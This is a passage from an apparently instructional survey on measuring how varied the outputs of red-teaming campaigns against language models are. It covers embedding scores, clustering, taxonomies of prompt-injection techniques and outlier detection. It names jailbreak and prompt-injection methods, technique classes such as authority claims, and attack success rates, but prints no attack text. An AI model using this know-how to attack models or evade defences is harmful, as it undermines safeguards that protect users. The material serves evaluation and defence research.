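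Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on the same sentences with other embedding models, including one that encodes writing style but little of the content. As they expected, the scores could not measure diversity of meaning with that model.

Switching between semantic embedding models had smaller effects. With two larger models, Qwen3 and E5, disparity was still the hardest property to measure and graph-based scores were still the strongest family on average, but the performance of individual scores changed more. Mean pairwise distance, for example, measured variety and balance poorly with MiniLM but fairly well with Qwen3. With E5, it measured balance well and variety poorly. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. A red-teamer who changes the embedding model may therefore also need to change the score.

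Even a good model of meaning mixes an attack's goal, strategy and wording into one distance. Researchers have tried several ways to separate them.

### Removing the goal from the embedding

Suppose a red-teamer wants to know how varied the strategies are, whatever the attacks ask for. In a toy embedding, the first two numbers represent the goal (an insult or a phone number) and the last two represent the framing (a story or a poem):

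- an insult requested as a story: (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- a phone number requested as a story: (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)
- an insult requested as a poem: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)

The two stories are 0.64 apart and the two insults are 0.36 apart, so a change of goal adds more distance than a change of framing. If the red-teamer deletes the first two numbers, the distance between the stories falls to 0 and the distance between the insults rises to 1.

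In real embeddings, information about the goal shares positions with other information. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a system that trains a model to write attacks spread over several messages, therefore uses LEACE, which finds and removes the directions in the embedding space that allow a linear classifier to predict the goal. A red-teamer could instead mask the goal in the text before embedding it, but this would leave in hints of the goal elsewhere in the attack.

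The correction can change scores drastically. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, one attack method's mean distance fell from 0.305 to 0.004 when the goal was removed. Its attacks were nearly identical apart from what they asked for. The correction also moved *CoFiBreak*'s own attacks from joint fifth of ten methods to first. The comparison somewhat favors *CoFiBreak*, because its training had rewarded diversity in embeddings with the goal removed.

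A count of attack strategies gives better evidence for the correction. On HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, *CoFiBreak* scored 1.1 times as high as a rival method, SEMA, before the goal was removed and 1.8 times as high afterwards. When a separate procedure labelled the successful attacks using a fixed list of 397 strategies, *CoFiBreak* had used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA for the same number of successes. The corrected scores matched that ratio much more closely, but this is only one pair of methods.

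Removing the goal would be a mistake for a red-teamer who wants to know how many kinds of harm a campaign covered, because the score then needs to measure differences between goals.

### Measuring the change from another attack

Many automated attackers start from a seed, an existing harmful request, and rewrite it. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, measured the diversity of the changes instead of the diversity of the finished attacks. They subtracted the seed's embedding from the attack's embedding and averaged the straight-line distances between the resulting vectors. For attacks *a*₁ and *a*₂ with seeds *s*₁ and *s*₂, the distance is

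‖(*a*₁ − *s*₁) − (*a*₂ − *s*₂)‖.

If the attacker always makes the same change, such as moving the request into the 1920s, the vectors should be similar and the score low, even when the seeds are unrelated. A variant subtracts the most similar unsuccessful attack instead of the seed, to capture the small change that turned a failed attack into a successful one.

These scores can disagree with diversity measured by word overlap. When the attacker wrote in the voice of a historical revisionist, that measure fell from 0.61 to 0.51, while the seed-based score hardly changed (from 1.65 to 1.66) and its variant rose from 0.92 to 0.96. In the later *PersonaTeaming* tests on six target models, the seed-based score again stayed near the baseline for attacks written in the voices of expert red-teamers. *PersonaTeaming* takes this as confirmation that the attacks were still novel.

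That evidence is weak, because the score can be high without any novelty in the attacks. If an attacker writes the same text for every seed, *a*₁ and *a*₂ cancel out and only the distance between the seeds remains. For embeddings of length 1, ten copies of one attack with ten unrelated seeds would score √2, or about 1.41. Completely unrelated attacks and seeds would score 2, so the reported values of about 1.65 lie between the two. The variant has a different problem, which is that its score tends to rise when an attacker fails less often, because there are fewer unsuccessful attacks to compare with and the nearest one tends to be farther away.

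### Embedding the topic of the attack and the output together

In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted a score that depends only on the harmful topic, not on wording or strategy. They took embeddings from LLaMA-Guard, a model that detects and classifies unsafe conversations. LLaMA-Guard takes the attack and the target model's output together as input, so the same attack can have different embeddings if it gets different outputs. The topic diversity of an attack-output pair is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours.

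Ding and colleagues tested the idea by comparing sets of attacks that reuse one template for many topics with sets that use many templates for one topic. A good topic score should be high for the first kind of set and low for the second.

| Attacks in the set | Ordinary sentence embedding | LLaMA-Guard | DuoGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.12–0.26 |
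| Many templates, one topic | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The ordinary embedding mostly gave higher diversity scores to the sets with a single topic, which should have scored lower. LLaMA-Guard clearly separated these sets from the others. The other two safety models did not, so training a model to detect harm doesn't guarantee a good topic embedding. LLaMA-Guard learned from known categories of harm, so it could still place an entirely new kind of failure close to a familiar one.

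The topic score detected repetition that other scores did not. CALM, an attacker trained with a reward for varied wording, had higher word-level diversity than an older method (0.21 versus 0.15) but lower topic diversity (0.011 versus 0.021). Most of CALM's attacks were stories about assassins.

Ding and colleagues also compared diversity with the attack success rate (ASR) across RedTopic and eight existing methods. Neither word-level nor sentence-level diversity had a clear relationship with the ASR. Among the existing methods, those with higher success rates tended to have lower topic diversity. With so few methods, this pattern may reflect how they work more than a general rule. Methods that start from a fixed list of topics covered more topics and succeeded less often than methods that learn their own goals.

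Results from other systems are mixed. Tava's attacks became more alike as their success rate rose, but in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more diverse successful attacks. Both studies measured diversity within each goal, while Ding and colleagues measured the spread of topics across whole campaigns.

### Distortions in the embedding space

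Some properties of embeddings affect the scores whatever the red-teamer wants to measure. For example, all the embeddings from a model may point partly in the same direction, a property called anisotropy. If this shared direction accounts for half of every embedding's squared length, two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0. Ten unrelated outputs then have a mean pairwise distance of 0.5 instead of 1, and a Vendi Score of 5.3 instead of 10.

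Su and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may explain part of the drop between simulated vectors and Wikipedia sentences, though they did not test this. They also mention hubness, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of very many others. This could distort nearest-neighbour scores such as Chamfer distance.

Subtracting an average embedding from each item's embedding can correct for a direction they all share. The average should come from a separate collection of texts, because subtracting the average of the outputs being tested can erase the differences the red-teamer wants to measure. After that subtraction, any ten outputs that were equally far from their average have a mean pairwise distance of 1.11, whether they are rewordings of one sentence or unrelated.

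Cosine values also depend on how the embedding model was trained. Su and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen3 and E5 optimized them for search and ranking. A search model only needs to rank the relevant text above the others, and similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 work as well for this as 0.6 and 0.2. The mean distance could therefore differ severalfold between two embedding models that produce identical rankings. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.95, but with another embedding model that cutoff might catch far more pairs or almost none.

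Text length is also a concern because attackers often change how much they write during training. Longer attacks share more common words, which lowers diversity scores based on word overlap. The effect on embeddings is less clear. As a precaution, Tava added a comparison limited to attacks of similar length, and Ding and colleagues found that topic diversity stayed stable when they changed the maximum attack length. Neither experiment isolates the effect of length on the embeddings.

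### Image encoders

The same choice arises with images, where the embedding model is usually called an encoder. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) computed Vendi Scores for generated images with SSCD, an encoder designed to detect copied pictures. SSCD largely ignores changes in brightness and colour, because a copy detector should recognize a picture despite them, but it remains sensitive to what the picture shows and how the parts are arranged.

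Because of this emphasis, a brightened copy of a violent image would add almost nothing to the score, as it should. But if an image generator lightened people's skin, SSCD might treat part of that failure as only a change in lighting. Li and colleagues also thought the Vendi Score did not fully reflect the variety of styles in their images.

Differences in arrangement can give a set a high diversity score. Li and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt, and the average Vendi Scores of four unmodified image generators ranged from 12.2 to 14.1 out of a possible 16. Sixteen harmful images of one subject in different poses could probably score about as high, although a developer might regard them all as a single failure.

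CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, is better suited to comparing what images depict. Li and colleagues used it to compare generated images with real ones, but they note that CLIP-based scores often fail to distinguish better from worse matches when a prompt specifies how objects are arranged. A red-teamer who uses CLIP to look for a harmful combination of harmless objects could therefore miss it.

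## Sorting outputs into clusters and categories

A red-teamer has to sort the outputs into kinds to find out which failures a developer needs to fix, because a diversity score such as 2.45 doesn't identify them. The main methods are to cluster the outputs' embeddings, to ask a judge which outputs are equivalent, and to label each output from a fixed list. These methods can give quite different counts of kinds for the same outputs.

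### Clustering embeddings

A typical clustering pipeline has four steps:

1. Convert each output into an embedding.
2. If desired, compress the embeddings from hundreds of numbers to a few, for example with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Group the points with a clustering algorithm.
4. Read some outputs from each group and give the group a name. A person or a language model can do this.

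The best-known algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Because the user chooses k, the number of clusters doesn't show how many kinds of output there are. Perez and colleagues sorted questions into 100 clusters, for example, but that doesn't mean there were 100 kinds of question. For the ten harmful outputs in the earlier example (six insults, three phone numbers and one medical claim), the best division with k = 2 puts the medical claim with the phone numbers.

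HDBSCAN, a density method, groups points in crowded regions separated by emptier ones and leaves isolated points unclustered. It determines the number of clusters, but the user sets the minimum cluster size. In the example, a minimum of two would allow one cluster of insults and another of phone numbers, while a minimum of five would allow only the insult cluster.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) set the minimum cluster size at 15, so a topic with 14 successful attacks could not form its own cluster. It found 14 clusters of successful queries in one experiment and 24 in another that had more successes. The higher count mostly reflected finer divisions, since both sets covered a similar range of harm categories.

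### Clustering by how the model failed

Clustering failures by embeddings of the question alone tends to group them by subject. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system that searches for questions a language model answers wrongly and tries to group them by type of error instead. GPT-5.2 describes how each answer differs from the correct one. The system then embeds the question and this description together, and groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN.

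To name a cluster, a language model reads a few failures from the cluster's centre and a few from its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These pairs indicate where the failure stops, which should keep the name from being too broad.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 19 clusters among the failures that ProbeLLM had discovered and 4 among failures on existing benchmarks. The clusters contained about 240 failures in both cases, so the number of failures alone doesn't explain the difference. But part of the difference may come from the search. When ProbeLLM finds a promising question, it often tries small variations of it, and a density method could easily count a batch of variations as a new cluster.

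Huang and colleagues also found that target models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, and concluded that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of diversity. But a model that fails more often gives HDBSCAN more points, so more groups reach the minimum size. The clusters were stable across a wide range of settings, although for five target models between 32% and 51% of the failures belonged to no cluster.

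### Testing whether clusters are real

A clustering algorithm can find groups even in random data, so it helps to check how well separated they are. A common measure is the silhouette. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A value near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative value means it probably belongs in a different cluster.

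*FailureScope* (2026) grouped tasks mainly by which language models failed on them, which proved more informative than the tasks' content. To test the clusters, the researchers shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks 1,000 times. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks. The silhouette score of the real data was well outside the range of the shuffled data.

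The test is more lenient than it sounds, because *FailureScope* kept the original cluster labels when it shuffled the data. The algorithm had fitted those labels to the real data, so they would probably fit shuffled data worse even if the original groups had arisen by chance. A stricter test would recluster each shuffled dataset, but *FailureScope* rejected this because it would take too much computation.

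### Thresholds and two-dimensional maps

Another way to form clusters is to link any two items whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) linked successful attacks from a public competition when their cosine similarity was above 0.8, to find attacks that worked on many models with only small changes.

The number of clusters can depend on the similarity threshold. For example, three embeddings at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.87 between neighbours and 0.5 between the outer two. If a method links outputs whose similarity meets the threshold and groups everything connected by a chain of links, a threshold of 0.8 gives one cluster and a threshold of 0.9 gives three. The single cluster at 0.8 includes the outer two outputs, even though their similarity to each other is well below the threshold.

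Researchers often plot embeddings in two dimensions and look for clusters by eye. The number of clusters they find depends on how far they zoom in. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) mapped successful attacks with UMAP and found smaller clusters inside a larger one, each with its own strategy.

A flat map also has to distort some distances. For example, it can't show that four completely different outputs are all equally far apart. If it places them at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs look 41% farther apart than the neighbouring ones. In one published map of several hundred attacks, the correlation between the drawn distances and the true ones was 0.71. It is therefore safer to run the clustering algorithm on the full embeddings, or on a version with more than two dimensions, and use the map only for display.

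### Grouping by functional equivalence

A judge can compare outputs directly, without embeddings. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied chatbots' answers are, defines two outputs as functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would probably not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition.

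The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to act as the judge. It was right on 79% of the other 100 pairs.

To form groups, the judge compares each output in turn with a random member of each existing group. The output joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Zhang and colleagues call the number of groups among k outputs distinct-k. The ten harmful outputs would have a distinct-10 of 3 if the judge made no mistakes.

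The judge's mistakes could greatly distort the number of groups, though. If it were wrong on a random 21% of comparisons, ten equivalent outputs would form 2.1 groups on average instead of 1, and ten different outputs would form 5.4 instead of 10. Real mistakes can't be this random, because the averages for the 20 chatbots tested ran from 1.76 to 6.74, a wider range than such errors would allow. The judge probably errs mostly on borderline pairs, which people also disagree about.

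The order of the outputs can also change the number of groups. A rude reply that contains a leaked phone number might match both a plain insult and a plain leak, even though those two don't match each other. If that reply comes first, all three outputs can end up in one group, but if it comes last, there are two groups.

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the one-by-one procedure by showing a stronger judge all ten answers at once and asking it to divide them into groups. They also computed the entropy of the group sizes, which is lower when most answers are in one group. For example, groups of 6, 3 and 1 and groups of 4, 3 and 3 both have a distinct-10 of 3, but their entropies are 1.30 and 1.57 bits.

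Tan and colleagues used these measures to study chatbots that store information about a user from earlier conversations. Without this memory, six chatbots, including GPT-6-Sol, gave between 2.3 and 3.7 different answers out of ten. With memory, the number of different answers fell by 25% on average and the entropy by 34%.

### How the judge's instructions change the count

A judge needs criteria for which differences count. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions to maths problems by approach. The model's groupings differed from those of human annotators in only 2 of 64 cases, but these were clear cases, on which all the annotators agreed.

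Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They worked with hypotheses in biology, each a chain of causes that leads from an initial event to an observed result. They rewrote some hypotheses without changing the meaning, and in others they replaced the initial event, which by their definition produced a different hypothesis. A weighted word-overlap measure, an embedding model and a judge all recognized the rewordings as equivalent. When the initial event changed, the results were very different:

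| Method | Altered pairs called different |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0% |
| Embeddings | 8% |
| Judge without criteria | 38% |
| Judge with written criteria | 83% |
| Judge with criteria applied step by step | 96% |

The experiment did not involve red teaming, but harmful outputs can differ in the same way, as in the earlier example of 40 grams of paracetamol instead of 4. A judge is more likely than an embedding model to catch such a difference if the judge's instructions mention that kind of difference.

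In red teaming, the instructions also have to specify who the sorting is meant to benefit. A developer looking for flaws to fix would probably treat two outputs that leak different customers' phone numbers as the same, while someone who wants to call those customers would treat them as different.

### Labelling outputs from a fixed list

The red-teamer can instead draw up a list of categories, called a taxonomy, before looking at the outputs, and have a person or a judge assign each output to a category. Suppose the list contains insults, leaked personal data, false medical claims, false legal claims and copied text. The simplest score is coverage:

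coverage = (categories with at least one success) / (categories on the list).

The ten harmful outputs belong to three of the five categories, so coverage is 0.6.

*ASPIRE* uses two other scores that depend on how evenly the successes are spread. If *p*ₖ is the share of successes in category k, the Gini-Simpson index is

Gini-Simpson = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ².

The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories, when the same success can be drawn twice. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If the same success can't be drawn twice, the result is 0.60, which is also the mean pairwise distance in this example. *ASPIRE* reports this second version because the plain index is too low on average in small samples.

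Normalised entropy divides the Shannon entropy by the highest value it could have with K categories on the list:

normalised entropy = −(Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln K.

For the ten outputs, this is 0.898 / ln 5 = 0.56. The result depends on the number of categories on the list. It would be 0.82 with only the three that occurred, and 0.39 with ten. The Gini-Simpson index would stay at 0.54, because empty categories don't affect it.

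These scores treat a category found only once very differently:

| Successes | Coverage | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 insults, 3 phone numbers | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 6 insults, 3 phone numbers, 1 medical claim | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 insults | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 insults, 1 medical claim | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Coverage counts a category in full after a single success, however many successes the other categories have. *ASPIRE* recommends entropy for its sensitivity to rare categories, and in the last row entropy is more than twice the Gini-Simpson index. But both values are so close to zero that a red-teamer would probably overlook the medical claim. Coverage, by contrast, can be too sensitive, because a single labelling error can add a category that the campaign never found.

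A list of categories can also have more than one dimension. Rainbow Teaming, introduced by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles and looks for an attack to fill every cell, according to *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). Ten risks and ten styles would make 100 cells, and the share of filled cells is a form of coverage. A campaign that used one style for every risk would fill only 10 cells, as would one that used every style for a single risk, but the grid shows the difference between them.

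### ASPIRE's count of unique vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* extends this idea to three dimensions. It counts each combination of consequence, method and location of the planted text as one unique vulnerability once a test of that combination succeeds. One part of the system, called Explore, proposes tests in areas it has not yet examined. Another, called Exploit, repeats, repairs and extends promising tests. The researchers ran each part alone and then both together:

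| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The search aimed only at success had a higher ASR than the exploring search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, so a developer comparing the two by ASR alone would have chosen the one that missed most of the problems. The combined search did best on both measures, although it may have run more tests, since each part could propose up to eight per round.

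The counts probably overstate the number of separate flaws. If the same method causes the same theft from an email body and from an attached file, *ASPIRE* counts two vulnerabilities, even though a developer might fix both with one change.

Which defence looked better also depended on the measure. Of the three tested, PI-Guard lowered the ASR most, from 52.4% to 42.0% on one benchmark, where MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But *ASPIRE* found more unique vulnerabilities with PI-Guard in place (84) than with MELON (78).

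### Comparing attackers with AutoPI

*ASPIRE* makes a separate list of consequences for each agent, so its counts are hard to compare with those of other attackers. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes PIAtlas, a shared taxonomy for prompt injection. It classifies injected text by how it is written to override the model's instructions, regardless of what it asks for or where it appears. The paper's automated attacker, AutoPI, writes and scores attacks using a version of the taxonomy with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

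To score an attacker, Damianakis and Psounis take its first success in each test scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 labels the techniques in that text three times, without information about which attacker wrote it or which technique the attacker intended. A technique counts if at least two labellings include it. Coverage is the share of the 34 techniques with at least one success.

An attack can combine several techniques, so the shares of the techniques don't add up to 1 and the Gini-Simpson index doesn't apply directly. Damianakis and Psounis use the Jaccard distance instead. For two attacks with sets of techniques A and B,

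Jaccard distance = 1 − (techniques in both A and B) / (techniques in A or B).

If one attack combines an authority claim with urgency and another combines an authority claim with a fictional story, they share one of three techniques, so the distance between them is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average distance over all pairs of successful attacks is 0 when every attack uses the same techniques and 1 when no two attacks share any.

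Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three recent attackers, PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo, on a benchmark of 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. The AutoPI results in this table are for the version that tries every sub-technique and then revises the attacks that fail.

| Attacker | ASR | Techniques covered | Techniques in 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
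| AutoPI | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| AutoDojo | not available | 21 of 34 | 18.9 | 0.45 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but its attacks varied far less, and over 99% of its successful attacks contained an authority claim. AutoDojo has no overall attack success rate because it skips the hardest part of the benchmark.

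An attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique, so the researchers also compared the attackers on equal numbers of successes. They drew random sets of 98 successes from each attacker, since the weakest, the benchmark's own fixed attack, had only 98. They then averaged the number of techniques per set. With equal numbers, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from 9 techniques to 2.5.

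Comparing equal numbers of attacks isn't entirely fair, because an attack that combines more techniques receives more labels. On a second benchmark, where the researchers compared sets of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, but PIMiner's attacks averaged 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's 1.6. The Jaccard distance has the opposite bias because small sets of labels tend to overlap less, which explains part of AutoPI's high value.

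### Checking for circular scoring

AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them, so its high coverage could be circular. The blind labelling is one safeguard against this. Of the successful attacks that AutoPI wrote for a particular technique, 78% were labelled with that technique, so aiming for a technique does not guarantee credit for it.

After masking each attack's goal, Damianakis and Psounis also computed the Vendi Score and the mean pairwise distance, which don't depend on the taxonomy. With one embedding model, AutoPI and PIMiner tied on the Vendi Score at 9.7. With another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI at most 11.8.

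The result with the second model is the more independent check, because the first model had instructions to represent rhetorical strategy, which is close to what PIAtlas classifies. AutoPI did lead with both models on the scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack could not break. The evidence therefore supports an advantage in variety on those harder scenarios, but not a general advantage across measures.

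Labelling errors matter more when there are few successes. Each attacker broke only four to six of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, so the researchers counted a technique only when all three labellings agreed. AutoPI covered nine techniques and CtH seven, which is too small a difference to mean much.

### Union Coverage

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, use the word coverage in another sense. Most attack methods have settings, such as a template or a number of rounds, and papers often report the ASR for the best configuration only. Maple and colleagues propose to report in addition

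Union Coverage = (requests that succeed under at least one configuration) / (all requests tested).

If one configuration succeeds on requests 1 to 6 out of ten and another on requests 5 to 8, the best ASR is 60% and Union Coverage is 80%.

They tested two attack methods on 100 harmful requests with small open models. For one method, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of the requests, and Union Coverage was 88%. For the other, which had 36 configurations, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of the requests on one model and 17% on another, while Union Coverage was 100% and 43%. A developer who blocked only the requests that succeeded under the best configuration would have missed many that succeeded under other configurations.

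Maple and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that different configurations expose different weaknesses. But repetition could explain much of it, because the union counts 36 tries per request and the best configuration counts only one. On the model with 43%, the average configuration succeeded 2.69% of the time. Thirty-six independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once on about 63% of requests. A fairer test would compare the union with 36 runs of the best configuration.

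Union Coverage also counts requests rather than kinds of failure, so a method could reach 100% on a list of requests by using the same trick each time.

### Fixed lists or clusters

The main objection to using a taxonomy is that evaluators can only count the categories it lists. Li, Li and Shao (2026) argue in *TreeTeaming* that attackers limited to a fixed set of strategies can't discover unforeseen vulnerabilities. The same limit applies to scoring. If an output represents a new kind of failure, the labeller has to force it into an existing category or leave it out. Either way, coverage doesn't reflect the new kind of failure, and the failure that matters most may disappear from the results. Clustering doesn't have this limit, and Ganguli and colleagues found their small cluster about animal abuse without listing that topic first.

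Damianakis and Psounis accept part of this objection. They call the completeness of their six classes a "falsifiable hypothesis" and plan to update PIAtlas as new attacks appear. But every addition changes the scores. If the list grew from 34 techniques to 40, AutoPI's coverage would drop from 91% to 78% even though its attacks had not changed. Researchers would need to state which version they used and relabel old results after each update.

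The usual argument for taxonomies is that clusters can't be compared across studies. The 19 clusters from *ProbeLLM* and the 24 from *Adaptive Instruction Composition* came from different embeddings, settings and numbers of failures, so nobody can tell which set was more varied. Someone would also have to read the clusters from both studies to match them.

Pooling the outputs can solve part of this problem. Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from existing benchmarks, clustered them together, and found that only a few clusters contained failures from both sources. Pooling requires access to both sets, though, and adding a third could change all the clusters.

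Taxonomies have the advantage only if researchers agree on one, and so far they haven't. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories. They compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes, many of which classify attacks by goal or by how the text reaches the model.

Clusters are also not a substitute for the categories on a list. When Damianakis and Psounis clustered attack templates without using labels, the clusters' agreement with PIAtlas was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Reaching that level required an embedding model with instructions to represent how a text was constructed, and agreement was lower when the same model was used without them.

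It makes sense to use both methods in most campaigns. Labels from a published list allow comparisons with other attackers and with earlier versions of the target model. The list should include a category for outputs that fit nowhere else. The red-teamer can cluster those outputs, or read them if there are few, to decide whether the list needs a new category.

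## Finding outlying outputs

A failure that appeared only once may not belong to any cluster or category. To find it among thousands of outputs, a red-teamer can compute how unusual each output is and read the most unusual ones first. *Outlier Detection Techniques* (Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek, 2009) starts from the classic definition of an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. In red teaming, that mechanism could be an unknown flaw in the target model, or something harmless, such as a customer writing in Welsh.

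### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The simplest outlier score is the distance from an output to its k-th nearest neighbour in the comparison set:

score(x) = distance from x to the k-th closest output.

The main setting is k. In the earlier ten-output example (six insults, three phone numbers and one medical claim), the medical claim scores 1 and everything else scores 0 when k = 1. With k = 3, the phone numbers also score 1, because each has only two others like it. With k = 6, all ten outputs score 1. Outputs in a group therefore look unusual unless the group has more than k members.

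Typical false alarms are outputs that differ in a way the embedding represents but the red-teamer doesn't care about. Replies in another language, garbled text and one-line answers among long essays can all be far from the other outputs.

### Density compared with the neighbours

Some kinds of output naturally vary more than others. If a chatbot writes stories as well as refusals, every story may be farther from its neighbours than any refusal is, and the stories will fill the top of the list. The local outlier factor (LOF), from Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, corrects for this by comparing the density around an output with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps:

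1. reach(x, o) = the larger of the distance from x to o and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x).
3. LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x).

A LOF near 1 means the output is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much higher value means it is an outlier. Suppose there are 500 refusals, all 0.01 apart, and 100 stories, all 0.3 apart. Another output starts like a refusal but answers the dangerous question, and it is 0.1 from every refusal. It ranks below all the stories by nearest-neighbour distance. But its density is 1/0.1 = 10 and the refusals' density is 1/0.01 = 100, so its LOF is 100/10 = 10, while each story has a LOF of 1.

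This sensitivity also causes false alarms. A refusal with an extra apology might also be 0.1 from the others and would then get the same LOF of 10.

Exact copies are another problem because an output with at least k copies has an average reach of 0 and therefore infinite density. In the ten-output example, this happens to the insults and phone numbers when k = 2. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions. They also found that a minimum k of 10 to 20 usually worked well, since smaller values let chance variation produce outliers even in evenly spread data.

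### Distance from the average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an output is from the average of the comparison set, relative to how much the set varies in that direction. For an embedding x, an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose replies have a standard deviation of 0.5 in topic and 0.1 in politeness, and the two are unrelated. A reply that is 0.5 from the average in topic has a D² of (0.5/0.5)² = 1, while one that is 0.5 from the average in politeness has a D² of (0.5/0.1)² = 25.

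This adjustment can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested both distances on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. It measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The straight-line distance from the average of the safe texts reached 0.733, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

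The main setting is the cutoff, and Kriegel and colleagues give a common choice, which is the value that 97.5% of outputs would fall below if the embeddings followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Even then, 250 of 10,000 ordinary outputs would exceed it. The distances also become more alike as embeddings get longer. With two numbers per embedding, the average D² is 2 and the cutoff is 7.4. With 1,024, the average is 1,024 and the cutoff is about 1,115, so a small error in estimating the covariance could change which outputs exceed the cutoff.

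The method also assumes that the outputs form a single cluster. If half the outputs are refusals and half are stories, the average lies in the empty space between the two groups, so a strange output there would look typical.

### Outputs that belong to no cluster

A red-teamer can also treat the outputs that a density method leaves unclustered as outliers. In DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, an output is "core" if at least m outputs, including itself, are within a distance ε of it. An output is an outlier if no core output is within ε of it. In the ten-output example with ε = 0.5, only the medical claim is an outlier when m = 3, but the phone numbers are outliers too when m = 4.

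This labels each output as an outlier or not but doesn't rank the outliers, and Breunig and colleagues caution that the labels depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings. The list of outliers can also be far too long to read, as with ProbeLLM's many unclustered failures.

### Improbable text

A language model can score an output without embeddings. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole output, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write it, is the product

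P(output) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T).

Each extra token usually makes the product smaller, so a list of the least probable outputs would consist mostly of the longest ones. Dividing by the length corrects for this:

average surprise = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t).

The correction can hide a short but serious error. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the average surprise is 0.69. If one token's probability drops to 0.001, as it might for a wrong dose, the average rises only to 0.76. A red-teamer looking for such errors could rank outputs by their single most surprising token, but unusual names would cause many false alarms.

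The main choice is which model computes the probabilities. A model that is poor at Welsh would assign a low probability to every Welsh reply, whereas the target model might assign the same reply a fairly high probability after a Welsh question.

Broken text can also go undetected. Dorman and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories and searched for outputs that were very hard to read. Some of these repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability, apparently because it tends to repeat itself when the text is unlike its training data.

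### How well the scores find unusual text

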